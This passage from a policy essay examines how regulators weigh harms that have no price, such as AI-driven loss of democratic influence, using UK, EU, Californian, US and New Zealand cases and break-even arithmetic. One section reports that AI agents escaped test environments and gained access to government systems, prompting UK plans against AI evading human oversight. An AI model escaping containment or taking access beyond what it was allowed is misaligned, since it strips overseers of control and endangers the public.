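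Whether the benefit was counted once or every year could have changed the result. A single benefit of £100 million would leave option 2 with a total of about −£250 million. A benefit of £100 million every year for ten years has a present value of about £830 million, which would make the total roughly +£480 million. Neither total is reliable, because the 1% and the 10% are only illustrations, but the value given to one partly priced harm determined whether the total was positive or negative.

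British law also puts a price on some of the distress that discrimination causes, by letting tribunals award money for injured feelings. The guideline amounts the department cites run from £900 for a minor incident to £42,900 for a serious one. These awards compensate a particular person for something the tribunal has found happened. It would be much harder to use them for a loss of influence that affects everyone a little and that nobody can trace to one decision.

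The department warned that AI systems could manipulate people in ways that damage democracy. But its summary of benefits has rows for businesses and consumers and none for citizens, so there was no place to record the harm of a less responsive government, even as "low", "medium" or "high".

### Why it chose an option that lost money

The department judged the options against three aims: economic growth, public trust and British leadership in AI. It listed advantages and disadvantages under each and concluded that option 2 gave the best balance between reducing risks and limiting the burden on business.

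Unpriced benefits clearly influenced this choice. Options 1 and 2 have the same monetised benefit, but option 2 costs £184 million more. By choosing option 2, the department implied that a "medium" rather than "low" reduction in harm, together with clearer rules for business, was worth at least that much. It did not think that going from "medium" to "high" justified another £7 billion. That judgement may have been right, but the labels are too vague to check it, since "high" could mean slightly more protection than "medium" or ten times as much.

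The department also treated uncertainty about costs differently from uncertainty about harms. It rejected option 3 partly because it could cost even more than expected, but accepted that option 2 might leave some harms unaddressed and proposed to monitor them and add rules later. This makes sense if harms become visible in time and the government can still correct them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be true of disempowerment.

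### What became of the policy

The government planned to start without legislation and add the legal duty on regulators when Parliament had time. After the 2024 election, the new government promised to seek laws for AI (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* later reported a delay of at least a year. The programme of laws announced in May 2026 had no AI bill either (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026).

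In September 2026 Britain was still relying on existing laws and regulators (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). This is closer to option 1 than to the option the department preferred.

Pressure for stronger rules has since grown because AI agents escaped from test environments and gained access to government systems. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026), ministers said they would consider using a cyber security bill already before Parliament to introduce new protections, including against AI systems that evade human oversight. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the government had proposed a clause giving it broad powers to inspect AI companies, wherever they are based, and test their systems.

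Visible incidents can therefore make a government act on a harm that has no price.

### Counting what Europe saves

The European Commission assessed its proposed AI Act in 2021. In the summary, *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, it gave risks to safety and security and risks to fundamental rights as the reasons to act. An early estimate put the cost of compliance at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025. The Commission also estimated that human oversight, which the Act requires for high-risk systems, would cost a business using one about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. There was no comparable figure for how much a person benefits when someone can overrule the system.

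The EU still passed the AI Act in 2024. Its legislators judged that protecting rights justified billions of euros in costs, even though those rights had not been priced. The lack of a price mattered more once the Commission wanted to reduce those costs.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify several digital laws together. Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the whole package, including changes to data and cybersecurity rules, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. For the AI Act, Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million a year from extending simpler paperwork and other concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

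In *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, criticises these estimates as simplistic and one-sided. It also points out that the Commission proposed substantial changes to people's safeguards without fully assessing their effects. Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament, *A Digital Omnibus*, likewise distinguishes cuts in administration from changes to the safeguards.

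An estimate that counts only companies' costs gives the same figure for a saving whether or not it could harm someone else. A company that fills in one form instead of two makes a real gain if its system is just as safe, but if it saves the same amount by not checking the system, somebody else may bear the loss.

The European Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act in June 2026, and national governments gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Song (2026), in the South Korean outlet Wikitree, cites an estimate that compliance costs €29,300 a year per system.

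At that rate, the 16-month delay saves a company about €39,000 per system. During the delay, a rejected job applicant goes without the protections that the Act would have provided. Because only the saving has been given a monetary value, the delay may look better than it is.

The delay might still be justified, because companies can waste money complying with rules before the technical standards are ready, and the main duties remain in the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) also criticises the reform, but because she considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. She sees the changes as mostly cosmetic, since they give the EU more time without solving the problem.

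### California's cost estimates

California's privacy regulator has written rules for companies that use automated systems to make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. The regulator narrowed its draft in May 2025 after business groups and the governor objected. The final rules cover systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The regulator estimated that the changes would reduce businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million.

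Some people lost protections that the earlier draft would have given them, and that loss had no dollar figure to compare with the $691 million saved. The regulator had priced some benefits of its wider package, but these came from preventing cybercrime, not from giving people more control over automated decisions. The rules took effect in January 2026, and companies have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

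A separate bill, AB 1018, would go further by letting people ask for a human decision in many cases, correct errors in their data and appeal. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), by an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, collects the state's own cost estimates. The University of California's health system expected to pay $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year afterwards. The courts might need hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The state water board warned that the bill was so broad it might cover Excel workbooks. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025.

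Rinehart also asked four AI chatbots to estimate the cost to private companies. Their estimates for one company over ten years ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. Multiplying such figures by the number of businesses that might be affected gave totals in the billions or trillions of dollars. Rinehart calls the totals rough and accepts that they are too high, because the industry categories include many companies the bill would not cover.

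Rinehart agrees that human oversight has clear value when the stakes are high, but suggests that the cost of requiring it so widely may be close to exceeding the benefits. The cost estimates alone can't show that. State agencies reasonably prepared theirs to tell legislators how the bill would affect the budget, so those estimates leave out the value of the right to a human decision.

Rinehart's better argument is that requiring oversight can harm people. A small bank that can't afford to comply might stop using software that lets it lend to more poor customers. An assessment would also be one-sided if it priced the applicant's right to appeal but ignored the loans the bank no longer made.

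### What US rules tell federal agencies to do

Federal agencies have explicit permission to consider effects they cannot price. The 1993 order that governs their cost-benefit analysis directs them to include effects that are hard to quantify but essential to consider. The 2011 order that Bayefsky discussed adds that they may describe "equity, human dignity, fairness, and distributive impacts" in words, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give those descriptions.

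Circular A-4, a guide from the White House budget office, gives agencies detailed instructions for cost-benefit analysis. The 2003 version warns that this analysis is less useful, and can even mislead, when important effects can't be expressed in money. In 2023 President Biden's administration replaced it with a version that lowered the main discount rate to 2% and allowed agencies to give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 version, which uses discount rates of 3% and 7%.

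Discounting affects slow harms most. A loss of $100 in 30 years has a present value of $55 at a discount rate of 2%, $41 at 3% and $13 at 7%. Even if economists agreed on a price for disempowerment, an agency using the 7% rate would give a loss 30 years away less than a quarter of the weight that an agency using 2% would.

The same 2025 order required agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, and to keep the total cost of that year's new rules, minus savings from repeals, well below zero. A limit like this does not take benefits into account, so a rule that costs $1 million uses up the same amount of the allowance whether it saves 1,000 lives or none.

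In February 2025 an order by Trump extended White House review to independent agencies, which had been largely exempt. The order covers the Federal Reserve's regulation of banks, but not its decisions on interest rates. Bank capital rules are now subject to a review that did not apply when regulators raised requirements after 2008.

Before these changes, the review rarely stopped a rule because of a weak cost-benefit analysis. Agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during the review, counting withdrawals for any reason. Many analyses were only a few pages long, often written after the agency had decided on the rule, and had too little detail for reviewers to use them to weaken it. An administration that strongly wanted a rule on advanced AI could probably have issued one without pricing its benefits. This record is weaker evidence now, because the White House has more control over agencies and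 puts more emphasis on cost.

Congress can, without a cost-benefit analysis, pass a law that creates duties for AI companies, though an agency that writes the detailed rules would usually have to produce one.

### What courts ask for

In two well-known cases, US courts overturned decisions by financial regulators that had paid too little attention to costs. *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) concerned a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, that would have let investors who had owned at least 3% of a company for three years put their own board candidates on the company's ballot papers. The law requires the Commission to consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and investment. The court found that the Commission had not properly estimated what companies would spend on fighting these candidates, and had too little evidence that the rule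 would improve boards' performance.

The rule would have given shareholders more say over companies they partly owned, which makes the case relevant to self-government. The Commission considered this greater say one of the rule's purposes, but the case depended largely on whether the rule would make companies more valuable. Having a say can be hard to defend as a benefit when the law requires regulators to consider efficiency.

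*MetLife v. FSOC* (2016) concerned a decision by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, to put the insurer MetLife under stricter supervision. The council had decided that MetLife was so large and connected that its failure could endanger the financial system, and argued that it did not have to consider what the supervision would cost the company. The judge disagreed and cancelled the decision, partly because heavy costs might themselves weaken MetLife. The council had also not estimated how likely MetLife was to get into trouble, although its own guidance had indicated that it would make such an estimate. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018.

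Neither court required a price for every benefit. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), the appeals court that had struck down the shareholder rule upheld a rule requiring some investment funds to register and report data. The regulator had not estimated how much the data would help prevent future crises, and the court held that the law did not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable".

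The Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a case about mercury from power stations. It held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should have considered costs before deciding to regulate, but did not require the agency to put a monetary value on every advantage and disadvantage.

An AI regulator could therefore defend an unpriced benefit if it estimated the costs seriously and explained why it had not priced the benefit. In the years before 2025, courts overturned about 30% of challenged rules, but seldom because of the content of the cost-benefit analysis. The MetLife decision may be the more worrying precedent for rules on disempowerment, because a judge may ask how likely the loss of self-government is even if the regulator can explain why it has no price.

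### How often important benefits go unpriced

Environmental regulators have decades of practice at valuing things that have no market price. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, examined all 45 cost-benefit analyses that the EPA prepared for its major final rules between 2002 and 2015. In 80% of them, the agency left out benefits it had described as actually or potentially important, significant or substantial, because it lacked the data to quantify them. Sinden chose the EPA because experts usually regard its analyses as the best in the government.

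More research could fill many of these gaps, which had nothing to do with whether money can measure the harm. When the agency assessed limits on arsenic in drinking water, it quantified only two of the seven kinds of cancer associated with arsenic. For mercury, it priced one health effect, the lower IQ of children whose mothers, while pregnant, had eaten fish caught for sport in US waters. It left out fish bought in shops, which accounted for most of the exposure. By contrast, scientists would need a unit of measurement for democratic responsiveness before more data could help.

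Other counts show the same pattern. Sinden cites a study by the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner of 106 federal analyses. Only two of the analyses fully quantified both costs and benefits, and 36 did not quantify any benefits. A study of the European Commission's first 70 impact assessments found that only 28% put a monetary value on any benefits.

Sinden's 80% does not show how large the missing benefits were, or whether counting them would have changed any decision. In many EPA analyses, preventing deaths from fine particles (tiny specks of soot and other pollution) was a large enough benefit to justify the rule by itself. The mercury rule was expected to cost $9.6 billion a year, and the mercury benefits that the agency could price came to only $4 million to $6 million. But the equipment that captures mercury also captures fine particles, which brought total benefits to between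 $37 billion and $90 billion.

The unpriced harm from mercury made no difference to whether the rule passed the cost-benefit test. Similarly, bank regulators in 2010 could justify higher capital requirements by the output lost in banking crises, without counting political harm. A rule against human disempowerment by AI might have no other large benefit to justify it.

### When officials remove a price

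An agency can also stop pricing a harm that it used to price. In its January 2026 analysis for a rule on gas-burning turbines, the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its earlier figures had suggested more precision than the science supported. It said it would still estimate how many tons of pollution a rule prevented.

Coates made a similar argument about financial rules, but the evidence on air pollution is much stronger. Researchers have followed large numbers of people for decades to measure how fine particles affect death rates, and federal agencies have a standard value for preventing a death. Where the figures are uncertain, the agency could publish a wide range, as it did for mercury, where even the lowest estimate of the benefits was almost four times the cost.

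Without a price on the harm from fine particles, the mercury rule's monetised benefits would have been a small fraction of its cost, even though its health effects would have been the same.

In 2017 the EPA wanted to repeal a rule that protected wetlands. Sinden describes how the agency took benefits it had previously priced and reclassified them as unquantifiable, which cut the estimated benefits by 85% to 90%. The rule's costs then exceeded its monetised benefits, which helped the agency justify the repeal. The reclassification would have made no difference if officials had given the newly unpriced benefits their old weight.

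### Do officials treat an unpriced harm as zero?

One view is that a harm without a price counts for nothing in practice, regardless of the guidance. The wetlands case and the EU's estimated savings support this view. The other view is that officials and judges can read the text beside the figures and give it proper weight. Britain's choice of option 2 supports that, as do the many US rules that agencies issued without quantifying all their benefits.

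The second view is right that unpriced harms can affect whether governments act. If unpriced harms counted for nothing, Britain would have chosen to do nothing and the EU would not have passed the AI Act. But the US studies exaggerate how well unpriced benefits do, because Sinden looked only at final rules. The sample excludes any proposal that an official abandoned because it seemed to have large costs and no benefits, and nobody knows how many such proposals there were.

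The first view is closer to the truth when officials decide how strict a rule should be. They can say in words that oversight is worth having, but this is much less help in deciding whether a second reviewer is worth another £10 million, or whether people should wait 16 more months for protection. The side of the argument that has a figure is easier to defend to a finance ministry than the side that has only a label.

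How much an unpriced harm counts also depends on who is in office. In 2020, under Trump, the EPA reversed its finding that regulating mercury from power stations was justified, because the costs were far greater than the mercury benefits it could price. In 2023, under Biden, it restored the finding. By then there was evidence that the rule had cost less than expected, but the agency also gave more weight to the health effects it could not price. The capital benchmarks changed with politics too, but the range of published estimates somewhat limited how far officials could move them, and there is no such range for an unpriced harm.

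A regulator also cannot judge whether a "medium" reduction in harm is enough without knowing how much harm is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The first was that the government had not defined which harms and levels of risk it would accept.

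## Can a regulator ask how large the unpriced harm would have to be?

A regulator that cannot price a harm can still work out how large the harm would have to be for a rule that reduces it to be worth its cost, and then judge whether the harm is likely to be that large. This is called break-even analysis, and the White House budget office recommends it to US agencies when they cannot price something important. Its best-known advocate is Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews agencies' rules.

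### How break-even analysis works

Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, advises agencies to price everything they can before they consider the rest. In 2014, the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although the priced costs exceeded the priced benefits by about $200 million. It pointed to other benefits, such as easier parking and sparing parents from running over their own children, but did not work out what these would have to be worth to make up the difference. Sunstein suggests $30 a car as a low estimate for easier driving and parking. At that price, the rule would close the gap if it added cameras to about 6.7 million cars.

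An agency often needs only a minimum or maximum value to reach a decision. Suppose a company will make money on some flats if they rent for more than $800 a month. It doesn't know what they will rent for, but worse flats nearby rent for $900, so it can go ahead. Similarly, an agency can drop a rule if even the most generous estimate of its benefits is below its cost.

If an agency cannot find a minimum or maximum directly, Sunstein suggests comparing the harm with values that agencies already use. In 2014 these included about $9 million for preventing a death and $430 for an emergency hospital visit for asthma. If no comparison helps, the agency can at least state what would have to be true for the rule's benefits to justify its costs, so that others can check those assumptions later.

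The Department of Justice used this method to account for dignity in its 2010 rule on accessible toilets. For rooms with doors that open outwards, the priced costs exceeded the priced benefits by $32.6 million a year. The department expected people with disabilities to use these rooms 677 million times a year. For the benefits to match the costs, they would have to value their safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at about 5 cents a visit. Rooms with doors that open inwards would get far fewer visits, and the figure for those was $2.20 a visit.

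Sunstein warns that such small figures can mislead. A worker who visits twice a day for 300 days makes 600 visits a year, so $2 a visit comes to $1,200. People might accept the price of a single visit but hesitate over the yearly sum.

### The US rule against prison rape

The best-known use of break-even analysis was for a 2012 rule to prevent sexual abuse in American prisons, jails, police cells, halfway houses and juvenile facilities. The rule covers staffing, training, inmate screening and independent inspections. The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) put the cost of full compliance at $6.9 billion over 15 years, or $468.5 million a year at a discount rate of 7%.

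The department estimated that more than 209,400 people suffered sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities in 2008. It valued preventing the most serious abuse of an adult at $310,000, using studies of what the public would pay to reduce crime, or at $480,000, using medical costs and jury awards for pain and suffering. The equivalent for a juvenile was $675,000. It valued preventing unwanted touching of an adult without force or injury at $600. On the department's preferred figures, the abuse cost about $52 billion a year in total.

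The break-even point follows from dividing the cost of the rule by the cost of the harm:

reduction needed = yearly cost of the rule ÷ yearly cost of the abuse

In prisons, the break-even reduction was 0.31% ($64.9 million in compliance costs ÷ $20.6 billion in harm), or 282 fewer victims out of about 89,700. Juvenile facilities needed a reduction of about 2.5%, because their compliance costs were much higher relative to the harm. Across all facilities, the rule had to spare 1,671 people a year from abuse, though the estimate ranged from 1,667 to 2,329 depending on the method. The number of assaults prevented would have to be higher, since many victims are assaulted more than once.

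These figures assume that the rule would reduce every kind of abuse in the same proportion. If it prevented only the most serious abuse of adults, at $480,000 each, about 980 fewer victims would be enough. If it prevented only the abuse valued at $600, it would have to protect about 780,000 people, far more than the total number of victims.

The department did not estimate how many people the rule would protect. It considered a reduction of this size plausible, and many prison agencies and campaigners agreed. One state agency objected that no data existed to predict the effect. The department replied that this might be true, but nobody had produced data showing its expectation was unreasonable. Sunstein broadly approved of the analysis but thought the department should have explained why it expected at least 1,671 fewer victims.

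The Department of Justice put no price on dignity in this assessment. It described dignity in words, along with prisoners' constitutional rights and the fear that abuse causes among other inmates and their families. The rule itself, *National Standards To Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012), says that counting such benefits would lower the break-even point, perhaps significantly. Dignity therefore strengthened a case the department had already made with priced harms. A rule against disempowerment might have to rely on unpriced harms for almost all of its benefit.

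The Department of Justice also explained why prisons' own records could not show whether the rule was working. A rise in reported abuse could mean that abuse had increased or that inmates had become more willing to report it. A law that made it easier to challenge decisions by AI would create the same difficulty, because complaints could rise even as the decisions improved.

### What the British options would have to be worth

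Britain's 2023 assessment of AI regulation estimated a shortfall of £7,510 million over ten years for option 3, the strictest. This is about £870 million a year, or £31 a year for each of some 28 million households, if the total is spread evenly over the ten years at a discount rate of 3.5%, with the first payment immediate. The table applies the same calculation to the other options.

| | Shortfall over ten years (£ million) | Shortfall per year (£ million) | Per household per year |
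|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: principles without a legal duty | 168 | 20 | £0.70 |
| Option 2: principles with a legal duty | 351 | 41 | £1.50 |
| Option 3: a single strict regulator | 7,510 | 870 | £31 |
| Option 3 if a third of AI systems are high-risk | 21,900 | 2,540 | £91 |
| Extra cost of choosing option 3 over option 2 | 7,159 | 830 | £30 |

The government preferred option 2, which implied that the extra protection under option 3 was worth less than about £30 a year to each household, after allowing for any unpriced drawbacks.

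Some of the £31 might come from harms that already have a price, such as discrimination at work, for which the government's rough example gave a benefit of about £100 million. If option 3 delivered that every year, the remaining harm would have to be worth about £28 per household.

A regulator can also compare the £870 million with the awards that British tribunals make for injured feelings. Option 3 would break even if each year it prevented about 20,000 serious cases of discrimination, at £42,900 each, or almost a million minor ones, at £900 each. Researchers could investigate whether AI causes harm on that scale, for example by sending employers' screening software pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or ethnicity.

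For democratic responsiveness, the nearest available price is the 71% of average income that British people put on free elections in a 2024 survey. If average income is £30,000, that is £21,300 a year. Counting only one adult in each household, the share of this value that option 3 would have to protect is:

£31 ÷ £21,300 ≈ 0.15%, or about one part in 700

The test looks easy to pass, because the share is only about 0.17% even at the lowest price in that survey, Portugal's 60%. But the survey asked about losing elections altogether, and people might not lower their price proportionally for a loss one seven-hundredth as large.

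Even if a survey about responsiveness itself settled that question, measuring the rule's effect would be much harder. Suppose the government introduced option 3 in some policy areas before others, and researchers compared how often public bodies did what most citizens wanted. A loss of one part in 700 might mean that one decision in 700 went against the public's wishes. No realistic study could separate that from the effects of elections, budgets and changing opinions. Researchers might detect a large benefit, but if they found no effect, the rule could still be doing enough to justify its cost.

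### Can agencies judge the limits?

The law professor Daniel Farber replied to Sunstein in *Breaking Bad?* (2014). He pointed out that agencies turn to break-even analysis when they know too little to make an ordinary estimate, and that they may be no better able to judge the smallest and largest plausible harm.

Agencies are especially likely to overlook a small chance of a disaster. Suppose a harm will probably cost £10 million but has a 2% chance of costing £5 billion. A rule costing £50 million looks too expensive if officials consider only the most likely outcome, yet the average harm is about £110 million. Farber notes that officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat such a risk as zero. Officials could make the same mistake about disempowerment if the early stages seemed harmless.

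Farber also doubts that comparisons with accepted values mean much. The $9 million figure for preventing a death comes from the extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, while the value of a wheelchair ramp may depend on what millions of other people consider fair.

The answer can also depend on how an official asks the question. Few people would say that making a lake slightly cleaner is worth more than a human life. But if they would pay 25 cents to keep a gallon of pollution out of the lake, and ten factories each release 12,000 gallons a day, stopping the pollution would be worth about $11 million a year. Similarly, £31 a year per household to protect democracy is only 60p a week, but the total of £870 million could also employ 20,000 officials at £43,500 each. A regulator should publish both the total and the amount per household.

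If such comparisons come down to intuition, Farber sees no reason to trust an official's intuition more than a bus driver's. He suggests asking a representative sample of the public about values and a wide range of experts about probabilities. This would make it harder for a few officials to get the answer they wanted. But it would not produce new evidence, and experts could still disagree widely about how likely disempowerment is.

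His most practical objection is that break-even analysis encourages agencies to compare a rule only with doing nothing. Because the prison standards passed the break-even test so easily, some groups asked for stricter ones. The department refused, partly because it feared that states would not adopt standards that cost more. A rule that has to reduce abuse by only 1% to break even may be much weaker than the best rule available. An agency can address this by calculating the break-even point for each increase in strictness, as in the last row of the British table.

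### Do unpriced values give officials too much freedom?

Marisam's reply to Sunstein, *Virtue Analysis*, is more favourable to the method. An agency that invokes dignity has to say roughly how much dignity is at stake, and critics can hold it to that claim. Marisam would therefore keep values such as dignity in the cost-benefit calculation if agencies follow agreed rules for counting them.

If harms to such values count as well as benefits, option 3's unpriced benefits have to exceed its unpriced harms by the £31. Those harms might include banning software that lets a disabled person manage their own affairs.

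The White House could publish a list of the values that count, or it could accept or reject values as agencies propose them and build up precedents. Marisam leaves the choice open. A list would limit manipulation, but officials might draw it up before they understood what AI could take away.

### Should agencies publish their best guess?

In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, Masur and Posner (2016) argue that agencies should commit to a number. They imagine a factory chemical that causes cancer in rats at very high doses. Some workers complain of headaches, but nobody has properly studied its effects on people. An economist might count the benefit of spending $1 million on masks as zero because none has been proven, but a safety official with decades of experience might recognise a pattern seen in other dangerous chemicals.

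Masur and Posner argue that the agency should turn the official's suspicion into an estimate. It should also plan how to test the estimate once the rule is in force, revise it as evidence comes in, and use figures consistent with those of other agencies. They cite the prison rule as a case where an agency did not go this far. The Department of Justice could have predicted, say, 3,000 fewer victims a year and checked the prediction against surveys of inmates.

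Suppose officials think a strict AI rule has a 40% chance of working, and that if it works it will be worth £50 a year to each household. Its expected value is £20, which is less than its cost of £31. A trial then gives a result that is three times as likely if the rule works as if it doesn't. The chance that the rule works rises to:

(0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 67%

The expected value rises to about £33, so the rule now passes. Anyone who disagrees with the original 40% can substitute their own figure and check whether the trial should change their mind.

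Agencies have a reason to resist making such an estimate, because companies can attack it once it is published. Masur and Posner suspect that some agencies call a benefit unquantifiable for that reason. They think this can lead to too much regulation, when officials use vague benefits to justify a bad rule, and to too little, when officials ignore benefits that would justify a stricter one.

Coates's warning about false precision in financial regulation applies here, since readers may forget that the 40% was a guess. But publishing the guess at least lets people notice if it is wrong. The proposal has a more serious weakness for slow harms. If no trial can show whether a rule protects democratic responsiveness, the first guess could stay in use for decades, and the loss might be irreversible by the time evidence appeared.

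### One missing number or two

Break-even analysis rests on a simple equation:

cost of the rule = amount of harm prevented × value of each unit of harm

If one number on the right is missing, a regulator can use the other two to calculate what it needs to be. For the accessible toilet rule, the department had an estimate of how many visits people would make but no price for dignity. The missing number in the prison rule was the amount of harm prevented, since the department already had a value for each victim.

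A regulator might get close to this position for individual agency. Suppose again that a rule requires chatbots to ask users what they think before giving advice, and that it prevents 9,000 people a day from acting against their own values. If the rule costs £50 million a year and prevents about 3.3 million cases, preventing each case has to be worth about £15 for the benefits to match the cost. The regulator could ask people who had sent a chatbot's message and regretted it whether avoiding that would have been worth £15 to them.

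Both numbers are missing for democratic responsiveness. The survey price of elections can stand in for one of them, but then the test becomes too easy to pass. At the Basel Committee's discount rate, permanently losing something worth £21,300 a year is equivalent to losing about £447,000 today. Option 3 would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of such a loss by just 1 in 14,000.

Nobody could tell a rule that achieved this from one that achieved a thousandth as much. A supporter could claim the reduction without evidence, and an opponent could claim that the rule would slow economic growth, make voters angrier and raise the danger by the same amount. The price of elections in the 2024 survey varied about threefold between countries, but estimates of the rule's effect could differ by a factor of thousands.

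The bank calculation did not have this problem. In all six of the Basel Committee's models, the first extra percentage point of capital reduced the chance of a crisis by well over the 0.14 percentage points needed to break even in the Committee's main case.

### When every small rule looks optional

The method can also go wrong when a loss comes from many decisions. Suppose AI could replace the human reviewers in 20 areas of government, and keeping them costs £40 million a year in each area, or about £1.43 per household. Losing the reviewers in one area does little damage while the other 19 still have theirs, so each household values keeping them at only £1. A rule to keep the reviewers therefore fails the test in all 20 areas. But keeping every reviewer would cost only about £29 per household, and each household might value that at £200, because if all the reviewers were replaced, nobody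 would be left to correct the government's systems.

The government could also make the opposite mistake and count the same benefit 20 times, if each of the 20 offices claimed that its own reviewers prevented the whole £200 loss. The Basel Committee avoided a similar error by assessing its capital and liquidity rules together.

The law barred the Department of Justice from imposing "substantial additional costs" on prisons. Some groups wanted the department to apply that limit to each standard separately, but it applied the limit to their combined cost. It reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have banned one very expensive standard while allowing many smaller ones that together cost just as much.

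A government could likewise assess the 20 AI rules as a package. It would still have to check each rule, since a strong package can include weak ones. Under the prison rule, for example, juvenile facilities would have had to reduce abuse by about three times the overall percentage to justify their share of the cost. The government would also need to know how many reviewers it could lose before the rest could no longer keep its systems in check. Otherwise, it could not tell whether the next replacement would cost households £1 or most of the £200.

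## Can a regulator set a limit first and use costs only to choose the means?

A government that doesn't know how much an additional reviewer is worth could still require ten of the 20 areas to keep theirs. Suppose all 20 areas matter equally, and reviewers cost £20 million a year in each of ten areas and £60 million in each of the others. Keeping reviewers in the cheaper ten would cost £200 million a year, compared with £600 million in the other ten, and the government can work this out without putting a price on anyone's influence. The requirement to keep ten is a risk limit, which is a maximum level or probability of harm set before weighing costs. The government then uses costs only to choose how to meet that limit.

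### New Zealand's 1-in-200 limit

New Zealand's central bank tried this with bank capital. In December 2018 it proposed that banks should have enough capital to absorb losses so large that they might occur once in 200 years. Guthrie (2019), in *Capital Review Background Paper*, set out the central bank's reasoning. Most research looks for the capital ratio that gives the highest average output, which leaves out people's dislike of risk. Estimates of how much they would pay for extra safety conflict, so the central bank did not try to build one into its sums. It adopted a rule with two steps:

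1. Require enough capital to keep the annual chance of a crisis at or below 1 in 200.
2. If even more capital would raise average output, require that as well.

The Basel Committee's 2010 figures can illustrate the rule, although New Zealand used its own model. In them, the annual chance of a crisis falls to 1 in 200 at a capital ratio of 13%. If a crisis costs 63% of a year's GDP, output is also highest at 13%, so the limit changes nothing. If it costs only 19%, output is highest at 10%, and the country gives up 0.12% of GDP a year for the extra safety of meeting the limit. If it costs 158%, the second step raises the ratio to at least 15%.

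Guthrie admitted that the central bank had no evidence about how much risk New Zealanders would tolerate, and described 1 in 200 as a starting assumption. Other financial regulators used figures from 1 in 200, for some insurers abroad, to 1 in 1,000, for earthquake cover in New Zealand. Guthrie also described harms that the 2010 calculation left out, including illness, broken families and unrest. With a limit, the central bank could take these into account without pricing them.

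In December 2019, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand finalised its decision to raise minimum total capital over seven years, from 10.5% to 18% for the four largest banks and 16% for the rest. The governor, Adrian Orr, said in *Higher bank capital means safer banking system for all New Zealanders* (2019) that the decisions were "not just about dollars and cents".

Ian Harrison, an economist who had worked on risk at the central bank, accused the bank of choosing the limit to get the answer it wanted. According to the NZ Herald, a central bank memo from as late as October 2018 included a suggestion to cap the annual chance of a crisis at 1%, or at 0.5% to match the approach in insurance. Harrison argued that the 1% limit would not have required any more capital, and put the cost of the 0.5% limit at NZ$1.5 billion to NZ$2 billion a year. *Reserve Bank's bank capital increase proposals*, a statement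 on Scoop, accused the central bank of making the change "on a whim".

The British economist John Vickers, whom the central bank later hired as an adviser, gave a different account in his *Report for the RBNZ 2025 Review of key capital settings* (2025). He described the 1-in-200 figure as roughly the result of a cost-benefit analysis that gave no extra weight to avoiding risk. Guthrie had also found that maximising output alone would lead to a similar capital requirement. But Guthrie's paper treats the limit as an assumption and the full cost-benefit analysis as future work, so the central bank probably picked the number first and found support for it afterwards. A limit on disempowerment would have no such calculation to support it.

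### How the limit was dropped

Political pressure built up before the new requirements were due to apply in full in 2028. The New Zealand National Party's *Reserve Bank capital review welcomed* (2025) quotes the finance minister, Nicola Willis, on a formal instruction she had issued the year before, in which she stated that she expected financial rules not to impede competition. Smellie reported in *Stop raising bank capital ratios now* that a parliamentary committee wanted the central bank to stop the planned increases at once.

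The Reserve Bank of New Zealand abandoned the 1-in-200 limit in August 2025. Its *2025 Review of key capital settings Consultation Paper* (2025) explains that it knew of no other country that used such a measure, and that a single figure did not suit its new powers for handling failing banks. The Reserve Bank would instead compare its requirements with those of other countries. The table shows the result for the largest banks.

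| % of risk-weighted assets | 2019 decision, for 2028 | 2025 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity | 13.5 | 12 |
| Other Tier 1 capital | 2.5 | 0 |
| Lower-ranking capital (Tier 2) | 2 | 3 |
| Extra debt that can absorb losses | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 21 |

The total is higher, but more of it is debt that regulators would have to cancel or convert into shares during a crisis. Vickers doubted that they would, since governments in 2008 had mostly rescued banks rather than imposing losses on the banks' lenders. He advised against this option and thought the risks to New Zealand's economy had, if anything, grown since 2019. According to NBR's *RBNZ rejected expert advice about capital requirements for banks*, all three of the central bank's outside experts were lukewarm about easing the rules.

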